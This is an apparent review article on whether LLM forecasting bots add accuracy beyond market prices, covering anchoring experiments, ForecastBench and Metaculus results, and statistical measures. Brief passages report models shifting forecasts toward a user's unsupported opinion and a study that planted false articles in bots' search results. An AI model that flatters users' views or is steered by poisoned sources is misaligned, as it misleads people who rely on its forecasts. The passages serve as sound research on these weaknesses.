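If the price is 45% and the model's forecast is 80%, giving the price a weight of 0.7 produces a mixed forecast of 55.5%. That weight was chosen using a separate set of questions, where any weight from 0.6 to 0.8 worked about equally well.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model without transcript, news or price | 0.2635 |
| Model with transcript and news | 0.1991 |
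| The same, with the price as plain text | 0.1674 |
| The same, with the price as a baseline to test | 0.1470 |
| Market price alone | 0.1402 |
| Mixed forecast | 0.1392 |

Adding the price as plain text closed a little over half of the gap between the model and the market, and asking the model to test the price closed almost 90% of it. But the second prompt also encouraged the model to stay near the price, which was much more accurate than the model on these questions. Giving the price more weight would probably have improved the score even if the model didn't examine the price more carefully. One could check this by averaging the price and the model's blind forecast with fixed weights, then testing whether the second prompt does better than the best such average.

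The model did worse than the price even with the second prompt, so its revisions did more harm than good when taken in full. The mixing rule keeps only 30% of each revision. Some algebra shows why that can help. Let d be the model's revision of the price p, let y be the outcome (0 or 1), and let k be the share of the revision that we keep. The Brier score is then

market's score − 2k × average of d(y − p) + k² × average of d²

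The table gives the score for k = 0, 0.3 and 1, which is enough to solve for both averages. The revisions have a root mean square of about 12 points, and keeping about 27% of each revision gives the best score. That improves on the market by only about 0.001, so no fixed mix of these two forecasts could have done noticeably better than the one the researchers used.

An improvement of 0.001 could easily be chance. Its standard error, calculated from the same figures, would be roughly 0.0009 even if the contracts were independent, and they weren't, because each call had about twelve. One passage in the paper gives the market's score as 0.1441, which would make the improvement larger, but the tables consistently give 0.1402.

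Kim and colleagues also looked at the 70 contracts on which the model and the market were on opposite sides of 50%. The market was closer to the outcome in 42 cases and the model in 28. The model did best when the price was between 50 and 70 cents, where it was closer in 22 of 38 cases. Outside that range it was closer in only 6 of 32. A model plausibly has more to add when the price is closer to 50 cents, though 22 out of 38 is weak evidence for this.

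### Why closeness to a price does not prove anchoring

Suppose a market price is 0.60 and three bots all submit 0.59. Without seeing the price, the first bot had forecast 0.58, so the price barely changed its forecast. The second had forecast 0.30 and moved because the market was busy and had a good record. The third had also forecast 0.30, but it would have moved just as far if the 0.60 had come from a random-number generator. Only the third bot was anchored, which nobody could tell from the submissions alone.

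A blind forecast distinguishes the first bot from the other two, but not the second from the third, because both of those gave the price a weight of about 0.97. Similarly, Dominus notes that a ForecastBench entry close to the current market price could come from a bot that used the supplied freeze value or from one that fetched the live price, and the score alone doesn't show which.

A proper test varies the price shown to the model and keeps the evidence the same. For example, the model might get the same question and articles in every run, but see a price of 0.20 in some runs and 0.60 in others. If it submits 0.28 after the low price and 0.52 after the high one, its forecasts differ by 0.24 when the prices differ by 0.40. The anchoring index is the first difference divided by the second, which here is 0.6. It measures much the same thing as the weight, but can be calculated without a blind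 forecast.

The test also has to vary the source of the number, since only an anchored model will have as high an index for a random number as for the price in a busy market. Another option is to give the model a number that the evidence shows to be wrong, such as a price from before a major announcement, and see whether its forecast still moves towards that number.

### Random numbers and reliable sources

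*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compared how recent models respond to a number when it is attributed to different sources. The models included OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The 50 questions were about facts, such as quantities with a known value. Each model saw a number that was either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5. The prompt attributed the number to an unrelated random-number generator in some runs and to a reliable reference source in others.

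The random numbers hardly changed the estimates from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The index was also small for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, at 0.039, but it was 0.946 for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Jhang calculates the index on logarithms, so if the true value is 300 and the random numbers are 200 and 450, Qwen3-8B's two estimates would differ by a factor of about 2.15 and gpt-oss-120b's by about 3%.

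This is good evidence that the larger models do not simply move their answers towards any number in the prompt. It is weaker evidence about forecasting, because these models could often answer the questions correctly already. Jhang dropped the planned significance tests of anchoring for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash because both answered so many questions correctly in a preliminary check. A hint is unnecessary when a model can already give the answer, such as the height of a tower, but nobody knows for certain whether a company will file for a listing by March.

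In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) found that gpt-oss-120b had an anchoring index of exactly zero on familiar facts and close to 1 on invented quantities, about which it could know nothing. The figure for people in the classic experiments is about 0.49. Bose points out that the high index on invented quantities may be rational, since the number in the prompt was the only information the model had.

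Forecasting questions fall somewhere between these cases, so we should expect even a model that is not anchored to move somewhat, and to move more when it is unsure. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models resisted anchors when confident, even if wrong, and followed them when unsure, even if right. A good market price helps a bot most when the bot is confidently wrong, but a bot that behaves this way will ignore the price in those cases.

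Another of Jhang's experiments is closer to forecasting, because the answers were probabilities that could not be looked up. The models judged how likely one of two options was to be better for a person making an everyday decision. When the prompt described one option as a default that someone had set at random, the judgements often changed little, and none of the planned tests confirmed an effect. When an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances recommended an option, every model's judgements moved by more than five points. The models therefore gave far more weight to an informed recommendation than to a random default, as they should.

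### Too much trust in a good source

A bot has to tell a good source from a random one and also give the good source the right weight, which is easiest to calculate when the prompt states how accurate the source is. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model answered a question, received advice with a stated accuracy, and gave its confidence again. The researchers compared the change in confidence with the change given by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability.

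Suppose a question has two possible answers. The model gives the first a 90% probability, or odds of 9 to 1, and an adviser who is right 80% of the time picks the second. The model should then divide its odds by four, to 2.25 to 1, which lowers the probability to 69%.

When the advice contradicted the model's answer, the models changed their confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule warranted. In the example, that would take confidence from 90% to about 36%. When the advice agreed with the model's answer, they changed it 1.1 times as much as warranted. If forecasting bots share this tendency, they will move too far toward a price that is far from their own view, but will adjust by about the right amount when a price confirms it. People usually make the opposite mistake and stay too close to their first estimate.

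A model may also use a number that it has good reason to reject. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave twelve models wrong answers to problems in arithmetic, logic and science, and in separate trials asked them whether those answers were valid. On some of the logic problems, models that had correctly rejected an answer still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when it appeared as evidence. A bot might likewise write that a price is out of date and then submit a forecast close to it, so such a remark in its explanation doesn't prove that it discounted the price.

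New evidence should still be able to change a model's estimate after the model has taken in a probability. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with coin tosses on nine open models. In one version, the prompt gave a source's track record and stated probability of heads, and the model then saw 16 new tosses. The researchers compared the effects of the stated probability and the new tosses on the model's answer to calculate how many observed tosses the stated probability was equivalent to.

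The result depended heavily on whether the final question was about the probability of heads on the next toss or the expected number of heads in the next hundred. The two versions should imply the same probability. With one, no amount of new evidence moved the model away from the stated probability, while with the other, the model gave the stated probability as much weight as 54 tosses. Larger models were no more consistent than smaller ones. This suggests that a small change in a forecasting bot's prompt could determine whether fresh news moves its forecast away from a market price at all.

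In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026), language models forecast companies' earnings per share from their official filings, with and without the consensus forecast of professional analysts. Showing the models the consensus raised the share of their forecasts within the analysts' range from 41.1% to 59.5%, but it also increased their average error.

### Tests on forecasting questions

Two recent experiments asked models about future events, but neither varied a market price. *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark for dishonest shortcuts by AI systems, includes seven forecasting questions, such as whether a treatment that halts Alzheimer's disease will be approved by 2040. The user sometimes added that they believed the event would happen, or that they doubted it. That opinion gave the model almost no evidence, so a large shift in its forecast would be hard to justify.

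The benchmark measures each shift as a percentage of the largest possible shift in that direction. If a model's default forecast is 40%, a sceptical user can lower it by at most 40 points, so a fall to 30% counts as a 25% shift. Anthropic's Fable and Opus 5 and Google's Gemini moved by only 1% to 7% towards a believer, but by 22% to 34% towards a sceptic. DeepSeek moved by about 50% in both directions. The benchmark uses questions chosen because models had already moved on them in earlier trials, so the typical shift is probably smaller. Still, the results show that even strong recent models can give weight to a poorly supported opinion, and that the weight can depend on the opinion's direction.

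*The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) reports a test in which researchers inserted false articles into the search results of forecasting systems and compared the effect with that of placebo articles. Five false articles moved the forecasts by 0.18 to 0.23 more than the placebo did. The shift was 0.26 when a planted article ranked first, 0.08 when the highest-ranked one was between seventh and twentieth, and about zero when the search returned none of them.

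The placebo articles also raised the forecasts. A test of market prices would need the same control, because a model might change its forecast just because it read another article about the event, whether or not the article included a price. The test would also have to keep the price in the same position each time.

Evidence is mixed on whether more reasoning reduces anchoring. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that reasoning reduced anchoring more than the other remedies it tried, but did not remove it. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), extra reasoning did not help. Asking the model to restate the anchor before answering reduced the effect on all five test items, but five items were too few for a significant result, and the effect increased in one model.

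Differences in design may explain some of this disagreement. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) presents 2,430 versions of a single anchoring experiment, which differ in the model, the question, the anchor's distance and how the prompt introduces it, among other things. Researchers could reach different conclusions depending on which version they chose.

None of these experiments changed a market price on a forecasting question while keeping the news fixed. Researchers could run an inexpensive test by taking a few hundred open questions, saving one set of articles for each, and running a bot with the true price, with the price moved 20 points up or down, and with the same numbers labelled as random. On the same day, they could calculate how strongly the numbers influenced the bot, because the anchoring index uses only the forecasts. They would need the outcomes to judge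 whether the bot gave the true price the right weight.

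## How much accuracy bots gain from seeing crowd forecasts

The leading language models of 2024 usually forecast better when the prompt included a crowd forecast, but most still did worse than the crowd forecast. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on questions from July 2024, including 76 "market questions" drawn from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Some prompts included the crowd forecast, which the benchmark calls the "freeze value", and some included summaries of recent news. The models either answered directly or reasoned in writing first.

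| Model and prompt | Brier score without crowd forecast | Brier score with crowd forecast |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, direct answer | 0.137 | 0.095 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, written reasoning | 0.133 | 0.123 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct answer | 0.155 | 0.117 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, written reasoning | 0.133 | 0.107 |
| GPT-4o, written reasoning | 0.125 | 0.113 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, written reasoning | 0.131 | 0.138 |

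Eleven pairs of runs high on the leaderboard differ only in whether the model saw the crowd forecast. The run with the crowd forecast scored better in ten of them, and the average gain across all eleven was 0.019. That is probably an underestimate, because a pair is missing if its run without the crowd forecast ranked too low.

The crowd forecast also changed the ranking. The leaderboard averaged a model's score on market questions with its score on database questions, which had no crowd forecast. Among the language-model runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked seventh without the crowd forecast and first with it, although its score on database questions was 0.138 both times.

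Alur and colleagues report that the market price alone scored about 0.096 on the same 76 questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best overall score of any model, but it scored 0.107 on market questions, worse than if it had repeated the market price in its prompt. (The 0.109 that Alur and colleagues quote for the best system comes from an earlier version of the results.) When they answered directly, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4 scored 0.095 and 0.096, about the same as the price.

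Written reasoning seems to have made forecasts worse when the prompt included the crowd forecast. Of the seven models tested with and without reasoning in this condition, six scored better when they answered directly. GPT-4's score, for example, worsened from 0.096 to 0.126 when it reasoned first. Without the crowd forecast, reasoning helped both GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A likely explanation is that a model stays close to the crowd forecast when it answers directly. With the reasoning prompt, the model had to list arguments for and against and form its own estimate, which gave it more opportunity to move away from a good forecast. Karger and colleagues did not test this explanation.

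Their scoring rule also favoured forecasts close to the crowd. While a market question was still open, they scored forecasts against the platform's latest crowd forecast instead of an outcome. Suppose the price was 0.30 when they built the question set and 0.32 on the day of scoring. A bot that copied the 0.30 would get a squared error of 0.0004, while one that submitted 0.50 would get 0.0324, even if 0.50 was the better estimate. Some of the gain in the table may therefore come from matching a later forecast by the same crowd.

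### Separating the price from the search

In 2025, Alur and colleagues reused these 76 questions to test the AIA Forecaster, which used a newer model and a much better search system. They tested every combination of search and market price, and blocked the largest market sites.

| Forecast | Brier score without price | Brier score with price |
|---|---|---|
| Bot without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Bot with search | 0.085 | 0.075 |
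| Price alone | – | 0.096 |

Without search, the bot was less accurate than the market price even when it was given that price, as happened in 2024. With search, it was more accurate than the price without seeing it, and more accurate still when it was also given the price.

Earlier studies had found that search did not help, and Alur and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that a market price already reflects much of the news, so a bot that has the price gains less from searching. The other is that earlier bots searched badly, writing a few queries and reading the results without being able to follow up. When they tried this method with the weaker of their two search providers, the score on the full ForecastBench set was 0.122, almost the same as the 0.123 without search.

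The 2024 results fit the second explanation better, because news did not help the models even when they had no crowd forecast that could have made it redundant. On market questions, adding news changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 0.133 to 0.137, GPT-4o's from 0.125 to 0.126 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 0.131 to 0.141.

In the 2025 experiment, giving the price to the bot without search closed about 42% of the gap between it and the bot with search. Yet search helped almost as much when the bot already had the price, improving the score by 0.028 compared with 0.031 without the price, or about 27% in both cases. If the price had supplied 42% of what search found, the gain with the price should have been closer to 0.018.

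Part of the reason is that the bot without search used the price badly. If it had copied the price, it would have scored 0.096, and search would then have improved the score by 0.021 instead of 0.028. Price and search therefore seem to overlap more for a bot that uses the price well.

Alur and colleagues' live test in August 2025 gives clearer evidence of overlap. The bot's prompt contained no prices, but on 1,750 markets that were still open, search reduced the average squared difference between its forecasts and the market prices from 0.091 to 0.052. Presumably the bot was finding news that traders had already used, although some articles may have quoted the prices themselves.

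Another 64 markets closed within days of the test. On these, the bot scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, which is worse than answering 50% every time. The price alone scored 0.111. Copying the price would have given a bot without search about 96% of the improvement that search gave, compared with about 65% on the 76 older questions. The difference probably comes from how much each set depended on recent news. The model's training data ended long before August 2025, and a market that is about to close often depends on events from the past week.

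### How a price hides weak research

In a competition that supplies market prices, a bot that searches well and ignores the prices would have scored 0.100 on the 64 live markets. A bot that does no research and copies the prices would have scored 0.111, a difference too small to tell the two apart on so few questions. But the second bot would have nothing to copy if it had to forecast the result of a vaccine trial on which there was no market. We should expect it to do very badly if the trial depended on recent news as much as those markets did.

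Alur and colleagues give a similar warning about extending results to subjects without markets, and it applies to one of their own headline figures. They report 0.075 for the AIA Forecaster on the 76 market questions, against 0.074 for superforecasters, and conclude that the two are statistically indistinguishable. The 0.075 appears to come from the run with the market price in the prompt, since the same system scored 0.085 without it. The superforecasters could search the web and may have seen prices too, so it isn't obvious which figure makes the fairer comparison. The 0.085 is the better estimate of how the bot would do without a market.

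The same doubt applies to more recent results. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, several systems are now statistically level with superforecasters. One of them, from the company Cassi, ranks above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The benchmark lets such systems use its crowd forecasts, and the ranking does not show how much of Cassi's accuracy comes from its own research.

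Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes this complaint at length. Good Judgment provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the complaint is reasonable. *Not So Fast* also cites a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market. In explaining one forecast, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A bot that follows the market closely will match it almost automatically, so a tie is weak evidence of the bot's own ability.

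Good Judgment's argument is weaker when it contrasts this with its own forecasters. Before the Fed's September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s, and the Fed did cut rates. If the market price was 92%, their Brier score was better by 0.006, and a forecaster who routinely rounds 92% up to 100% would have gained the same amount.

### What 76 questions can show

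Giving the searching bot a market price reduced its mean squared error by 0.010. That is a total of 0.76 over 76 questions, and a single question can account for all of it. If an event happens, moving the forecast from 10% to 90% cuts that question's squared error from 0.81 to 0.01.

The 42% is even less certain, because it is the ratio of two such differences. If one such question had gone the other way in the run with the price but no search, the figure would have fallen to about 8% or risen to about 76%.

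Alur and colleagues describe their bot's lead over the price (0.075 against 0.096) as significant, but they do not report a test of it. They did test a gap of almost the same size on the same questions, between the price and the superforecasters, and the p-value was 0.069, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Their tests also leave out variation between runs of the same bot, which would add uncertainty to any comparison involving a bot.

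It is also unclear how many of the 76 questions had resolved. Alur and colleagues write that every event resolved between July 2024 and June 2025, yet they list resolution dates as late as 2050 for this set. If they scored unresolved questions against a later market price, as ForecastBench does, the runs that included the earlier price had an advantage.

The gain might not be the same in other markets. Alur and colleagues also tested their system on 1,610 questions, drawn from 322 busier markets at five dates each. The market price scored 0.111 and the bot 0.126, so the price was more accurate. Seeing the price would probably help a bot more in markets like these than on ForecastBench, where some questions come from play-money markets. The gain was also larger in the earlier experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2 and GPT-5.1, whose blind forecasts were much worse than the crowd's.

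Seeing crowd forecasts probably improves bots' accuracy, since the gain appears in most of the 2024 pairs and in both halves of the 2025 experiment. The size of the gain is too uncertain for a developer to plan on 0.010 or any other particular figure.

### Market checks in a live tournament

In a live tournament, a bot has to find a relevant market before it can use the price. In Metaculus's spring 2026 survey, bots that checked similar questions or markets tended to have higher average peer scores (r = 0.34, p = 0.031, 41 bots). With so few bots, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.04 to 0.59.

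If market checks had no connection with scores, a correlation this strong would still turn up about 3% of the time. This correlation would be fairly good evidence if Metaculus had tested only market checks, but it tested 33 features. One or two of them should have p-values below 0.05 by luck alone (33 × 0.05 = 1.65). Four had p-values that low: use of GPT-5.4 for the final forecast, market checks, web scraping, and hours of development.

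Metaculus corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which estimates how many findings in such a group are likely to be false. The largest of the four p-values is 0.039. If none of the 33 features mattered, we would expect 33 × 0.039 ≈ 1.3 of them to have a p-value that low. That is about 32% of four, so the corrected value for market checks is q = 0.323, which is above the 0.05 threshold Metaculus uses for significance.

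A q of 0.323 means roughly that one of the four findings is probably a fluke, but we don't know which, so the correlation may still be real. Market checks are still reasonable to try, but the survey hasn't shown that they work.

Even a much firmer correlation would not show whether the checks caused the better scores. The makers chose their own features, and someone with plenty of time and money may check markets, scrape web pages and pay for the best model. Using GPT-5.4 had a correlation of 0.42 with the score, the highest of any feature. To explain the whole link between market checks and scores, it would need a correlation of about 0.34 / 0.42 = 0.81 with checking markets, which means nearly the same bots would have to do both. That seems unlikely for any one feature, but several together could explain the link, as could something the survey did not measure, such as the maker's programming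 skill.

The survey's sample also overrepresents prize winners. Makers had to answer to collect prizes, so 62% of the bots in the analysis had won one, compared with 28% of all participating owners. This could make market checks look more useful than they are, if some makers of poor bots with checks saw no reason to reply, or less useful, if the missing bots were mostly poor ones without checks.

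The survey question about market checks also covers several practices. A bot's maker would have answered yes if the bot found a busy market on exactly the right event and gave it most of the weight, but also if it read a loosely related Metaculus question and ignored it. The result therefore cannot be compared directly with Alur and colleagues' experiment, in which every question came with its own price.

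The findings from these surveys can change between seasons. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey*, which covered 39 developers in the autumn 2025 tournament, concluded that the code around the model makes a much larger difference when everyone uses frontier models. A season later, the choice of model had the strongest correlation with performance. For its summer 2026 tournament, Metaculus required a survey from both winners and non-winners. If enough non-winners reply, their answers will help show whether the link with market checks holds.

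### What bot makers report

Metaculus also published advice from 37 people who entered bots in the spring tournament. Three of them mention crowd forecasts as an input to their bots.

According to the most favourable reply, the two additions that improved the bot most were checking prediction markets for relevant questions and adding prompt rules on how the model should and should not forecast.

Another maker gave crowd forecasts a smaller role. This bot started each forecast from a base rate for that type of question, before the model had seen any news, and a hard limit kept the model from moving far from that rate. The maker called the base rate the bot's most useful feature, but also said that base rates, market prices and community predictions, "blended conservatively", had consistently mattered more than clever prompting.

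The third maker's fairly simple bot placed 20th in the autumn. For the spring, the maker added blending with community predictions. The maker also added a new way of averaging forecasts, a step that pushed forecasts away from 50%, more search queries, another research tool, and a rule that stopped the bot from forecasting when it had found too little information. The bot fell to about 63rd.

It would be wrong to blame the crowd forecasts for this. The maker suspects that the new rule made the bot miss questions, and thinks that the blending and the push away from 50% together introduced "correlated biases", but doesn't explain how.

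One possible mechanism is that pushing forecasts outwards can correct a language model's excess caution, but a crowd forecast may not need the same correction. If the bot and the crowd both give 80%, the correct probability, their blend is also 80%. Multiplying the log odds by √3, the factor that Alur and colleagues use, then raises the forecast to about 92% and makes its expected Brier score worse by 0.014. A bot could avoid some of this loss by correcting the model's own forecast before mixing in the crowd's. In the Metaculus survey, bots that pushed their forecasts outwards tended to score worse (r = −0.30, p = 0.055), though that result is no more reliable than the one for market checks.

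Reports like these show what people have tried and what went wrong, but they can't show how much accuracy a bot gains from seeing a crowd forecast. As Metaculus points out, many makers could not run extensive A/B tests, in which two versions of a bot differ in one feature, and some of the replies are closer to guesses than to findings. The first maker changed the prompt and added market checks, and the third changed at least six things at once. A rank also depends on who else enters, so a bot can fall from 20th to 63rd without getting worse if its competitors improve.

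A proper test would run two copies of a bot on the same questions and let only one of them check markets. It would need roughly a thousand questions to have a good chance of detecting a gain of 0.010, if the copies' scores differed from question to question as much as the market's and the superforecasters' did in Alur and colleagues' data. Two copies of one bot have much in common, so somewhat fewer questions might be enough, but the spring tournament had only 297 scored questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gap between the ten best bots and Metaculus's professional forecasters shrank from 1.25 points per question in spring to 0.26 in summer, but even this change was not statistically significant (p = 0.784).

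Testing on resolved questions would be much quicker than live testing, but one bot maker who relied on base rates warns that leaked answers made the bot look far better than it did in live forecasting.

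## Measuring what a bot adds to the price it saw

A low Brier score can mean that the questions were easy. If only one in ten events on a list happens, a bot that answers 10% every time scores 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual events. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) compared models with this kind of constant forecast on about 1,500 Polymarket questions. Forecasting the share of events that happened for every question scored 0.216. Four of Anthropic's Claude models, without search, scored between 0.183 and 0.192, so they improved only a little on the base rate.

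A bot that can see a market price needs a stricter comparison, because copying the price takes no skill and usually scores well. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's resolved market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If a price of 3% is right, a bot that copies it has an expected Brier score of 0.029.

Researchers have used three measures to test whether a bot's forecast contains information that the price does not. The score difference is the price's Brier score minus the bot's. The regression weight is the share that the bot's forecast should get in a mixture with the price. The gain in fit is how much a statistical model's predictions improve when it uses the bot's forecast as well as the price.

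These measures can give conflicting results for the same bot. Suppose 100 markets are all priced at 50 cents and half of the events happen. A bot forecasts 90% on half of the questions and 10% on the rest, and its forecasts are on the correct side of 50% for 65 of the 100. They contain information that the prices lack, but they are far too confident.

### The score difference

In this example the price scores 0.25. The bot scores 0.65 × 0.01 + 0.35 × 0.81 = 0.29, so the score difference is −0.04 and the bot looks useless.

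The score difference has a clear zero point, since a bot that copies the price gets exactly zero. But it doesn't change the order of a leaderboard on which everyone answered the same questions, because each bot's score is subtracted from the same number. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, confirmed this on 25 rounds of ForecastBench. In the July 2024 round, the price scored 0.069, so a bot that copied it would have beaten all 130 versions of the models. The best of them was GPT-4o at 0.100, and 14 of the top 15 had the price in their prompts.

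When a comparison covers few questions, one result can account for much of the difference in scores. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives scores of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket on 16 races, assuming a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still too close to call. About 40% of the gap came from Iowa, where superforecasters gave the winner 52% and Polymarket gave him 43%.

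### The regression weight

The overconfident bot is still useful to someone who knows its record. When it answers 90%, the event happens 65% of the time, so the best forecast is 65%. Moving there from the market's 50% covers 15 of the 40 points between the price and the bot's answer, which gives the bot a weight of 0.375. The resulting mixture scores 0.2275, better than the price's 0.25.

In general, let p be the price, b the bot's forecast and y the outcome (0 or 1). The weight w that gives the mixture p + w(b − p) the best Brier score is

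w = average of (b − p)(y − p) / average of (b − p)²

The top line is positive if the bot tends to depart from the price in the right direction. The weight is connected to the score difference:

price's score − bot's score = (2w − 1) × average of (b − p)²

A bot therefore beats the price only if its weight is above one half, but any weight above zero means it would have improved the price.

Alur and colleagues ran this regression for the AIA Forecaster, requiring both weights to be nonnegative and add up to 1. They scored the mixture on each question using weights estimated from all the other questions.

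| Questions | Bot | Price | Mixture | Weight on the bot (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,610 from busy markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) |
| 76 from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) |

On the busy markets, the bot was less accurate than the price but still got a third of the weight, and the mixture was more accurate than either. The formula above, with a weight of 0.33 and a score difference of −0.015, implies that the bot's forecasts were typically about 21 points from the price. Mixing them in should then improve the price's score by about 0.005, which matches the observed improvement.

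This is the best evidence in the paper that the bot has an independent signal, though the interval is probably too narrow, because Alur and colleagues do not mention adjusting for each market appearing five times. The interval also contains a mistake. They give the price's weight a range of 0.53 to 0.80, and the two weights add up to 1, so the bot's range should start at 0.20 instead of 0.12, though both are above zero.

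It is also unclear whether the bot saw the price in this test. If it did, some of its weight could come from correcting a general bias in prices. Prices in markets far from resolution tend to be too close to 50%, and the AIA Forecaster's last step pushes its forecasts away from 50%. A bot that only moved the price away from 50% could get a positive weight without finding any new information.

### A weight of 0.87 for a bot that saw the price

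On the 76 ForecastBench questions, Alur and colleagues conclude from a regression that the market price adds nothing to their system's forecasts. Most likely, though, the system had already seen the price when it made those forecasts, which makes the result less impressive. The forecasts scored 0.075, the same as the run with the price in its prompt, while the run without it scored 0.085. The paper does not state which run went into the regression, and the match could be a coincidence.

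Suppose the best possible forecast is halfway between the price and a bot's blind forecast, and the bot submits that midpoint. The regression will give the bot's submission a weight of 1 and the price a weight of 0, because the submission already incorporates the price.

The blind forecasts scored 0.085, better than the price, so we estimate that they would have received a weight above one half. The forecasts in the regression were typically about 17 points from the price. If the blind forecasts were at least that far from it, their weight would have been at most about 0.7.

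The mixture scored 0.079, worse than the bot alone at 0.075, because its weight had to be estimated from so few questions. With the ideal weight, a mixture cannot do worse than the bot alone, since it could give the bot all the weight.

The 0.87 still suggests that the bot added something to the price. A bot that only copied the price would never depart from it, and so could not improve on it. But the regression can't show that the bot would have done as well without a market.

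### The gain in fit

A bot's regression weight is unreliable when its forecasts stay within a percentage point or two of the price. A few lucky or unlucky outcomes can then move the weight from 0 to 1, even though the mixture of forecast and price barely changes. Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, prefers to measure how much the bot's forecast improves the fit of a model that already includes the price.

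The calculation compares two logistic regressions, a standard way to predict a yes/no outcome:

log odds of the event = a + b · logit(price)

log odds of the event = a + b · logit(price) + c · logit(bot's forecast)

The computer fits a, b and c to the outcomes separately for each model. The gain in fit is the average increase, from the first model to the second, in the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, measured in nats. For the overconfident bot, the first model gives every outcome 50%, while the second gives 65% to the outcomes the bot leaned towards and 35% to the rest. The gain is 0.046 nats.

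This measure doesn't penalize overconfidence, because c can shrink forecasts that are too extreme. A bot also gains nothing by moving every price away from 50% by the same factor in log odds, because the first model can already do that by changing b. A bot could still gain by correcting political prices more than weather prices, if political prices needed the larger correction.

Adding any variable to a regression, even a random one, slightly improves the fit to past data. With N questions, a useless forecast improves it by about 1/(2N) nats on average, which is 0.002 for 250 questions and 0.018 for 28. Vaticinus Research subtracts this amount. The correction matters here because the typical superforecaster in the data had answered about 28 market questions, while the models had often answered about 250.

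Across 25 ForecastBench rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, the models' average gain was 0.0012 nats after the correction, and newer models did no better than older ones. Superforecasters, who took part only in the first round, averaged 0.091. If every market stood at 50 cents, a forecaster would need to pick the right side 52% of the time to gain 0.0012 nats and about 71% of the time to gain 0.091.

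The result for the models is convincing but narrower than the study's title suggests. It covers models that ForecastBench itself ran, which could not do their own research, although some had news in their prompts. Outside teams also entered systems with search and other tools. These averaged 0.0040 nats, but almost zero without their best round. This evidence therefore leaves open whether good search bots add information to a price.

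The measure is also too noisy to rank individual bots and works only for large groups of forecasts. When Vaticinus Research split the questions in half at random and ranked the models on each half, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.87 for the Brier score, 0.22 for the regression weight and only 0.09 for the gain in fit.

In the July 2024 round, ForecastBench ran 17 models both with and without the price in the prompt. With the price, the models' forecasts moved closer to it, and their regression weights typically fell by 0.19. The models' gain in fit was close to zero in both cases (0.0008 nats without the price and 0.0028 with it), so the lower weights don't mean that seeing the price made them contribute much less.

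### How old was the price that superforecasters beat?

The superforecasters' gain of 0.091 nats may be too high. On 56 market questions, Vaticinus Research reports a Brier score of 0.131 for the price and 0.087 for the superforecasters' median. On 57 questions from the same round, Dominus reports 0.100 for the price and 0.083 for the superforecasters. One extra question can't explain the difference between the two scores for the price.

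The two analyses probably used prices from different dates. Dominus used the price on the day forecasts were due, while the 0.131 probably comes from the older freeze value. If so, more than half of the superforecasters' lead disappears when they are compared with the newer price.

Superforecasters could search the web, so one who copied the current market price would seem to add information to the freeze value, although all of it came from the market. The models couldn't look up the current price. To check that the superforecasters' questions were not simply easier, Vaticinus Research compared both groups on the same 56 questions. The superforecasters' gain exceeded the models' by 0.087 nats, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.177, but this comparison does not remove the advantage of a newer price.

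### The Copier Line

Dominus compared the market price with 527 ForecastBench entries that each had at least 50 resolved market questions, using results up to 11 August 2026. For each entry, Dominus calculated the difference between its score and the price's score, then resampled its questions 2,000 times to see how much the result depended on luck. After a correction for 527 tests, 442 entries were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was significantly more accurate.

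The count of 442 makes the entries look worse than they were. It covers entries that did worse than the price on the due date. Dominus describes the comparison as being with the price in their prompts, which was ten days older. An entry that copied the freeze value perfectly would have trailed the newer price by about 0.008 and, with enough questions, could have been one of the 442. The tournament leaderboard also had only 273 entries, so at least 254 of the 527 were not on it. These probably include many of ForecastBench's own runs without a price or search, which nobody would expect to beat a market.

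The finding that no entry beat the price also needs careful interpretation. With 527 tests, a single winner would need a p-value below about 0.0001 to pass the correction, but Dominus's method can't produce one below 0.0005. One excellent bot would therefore have failed the correction unless at least five others did about equally well.

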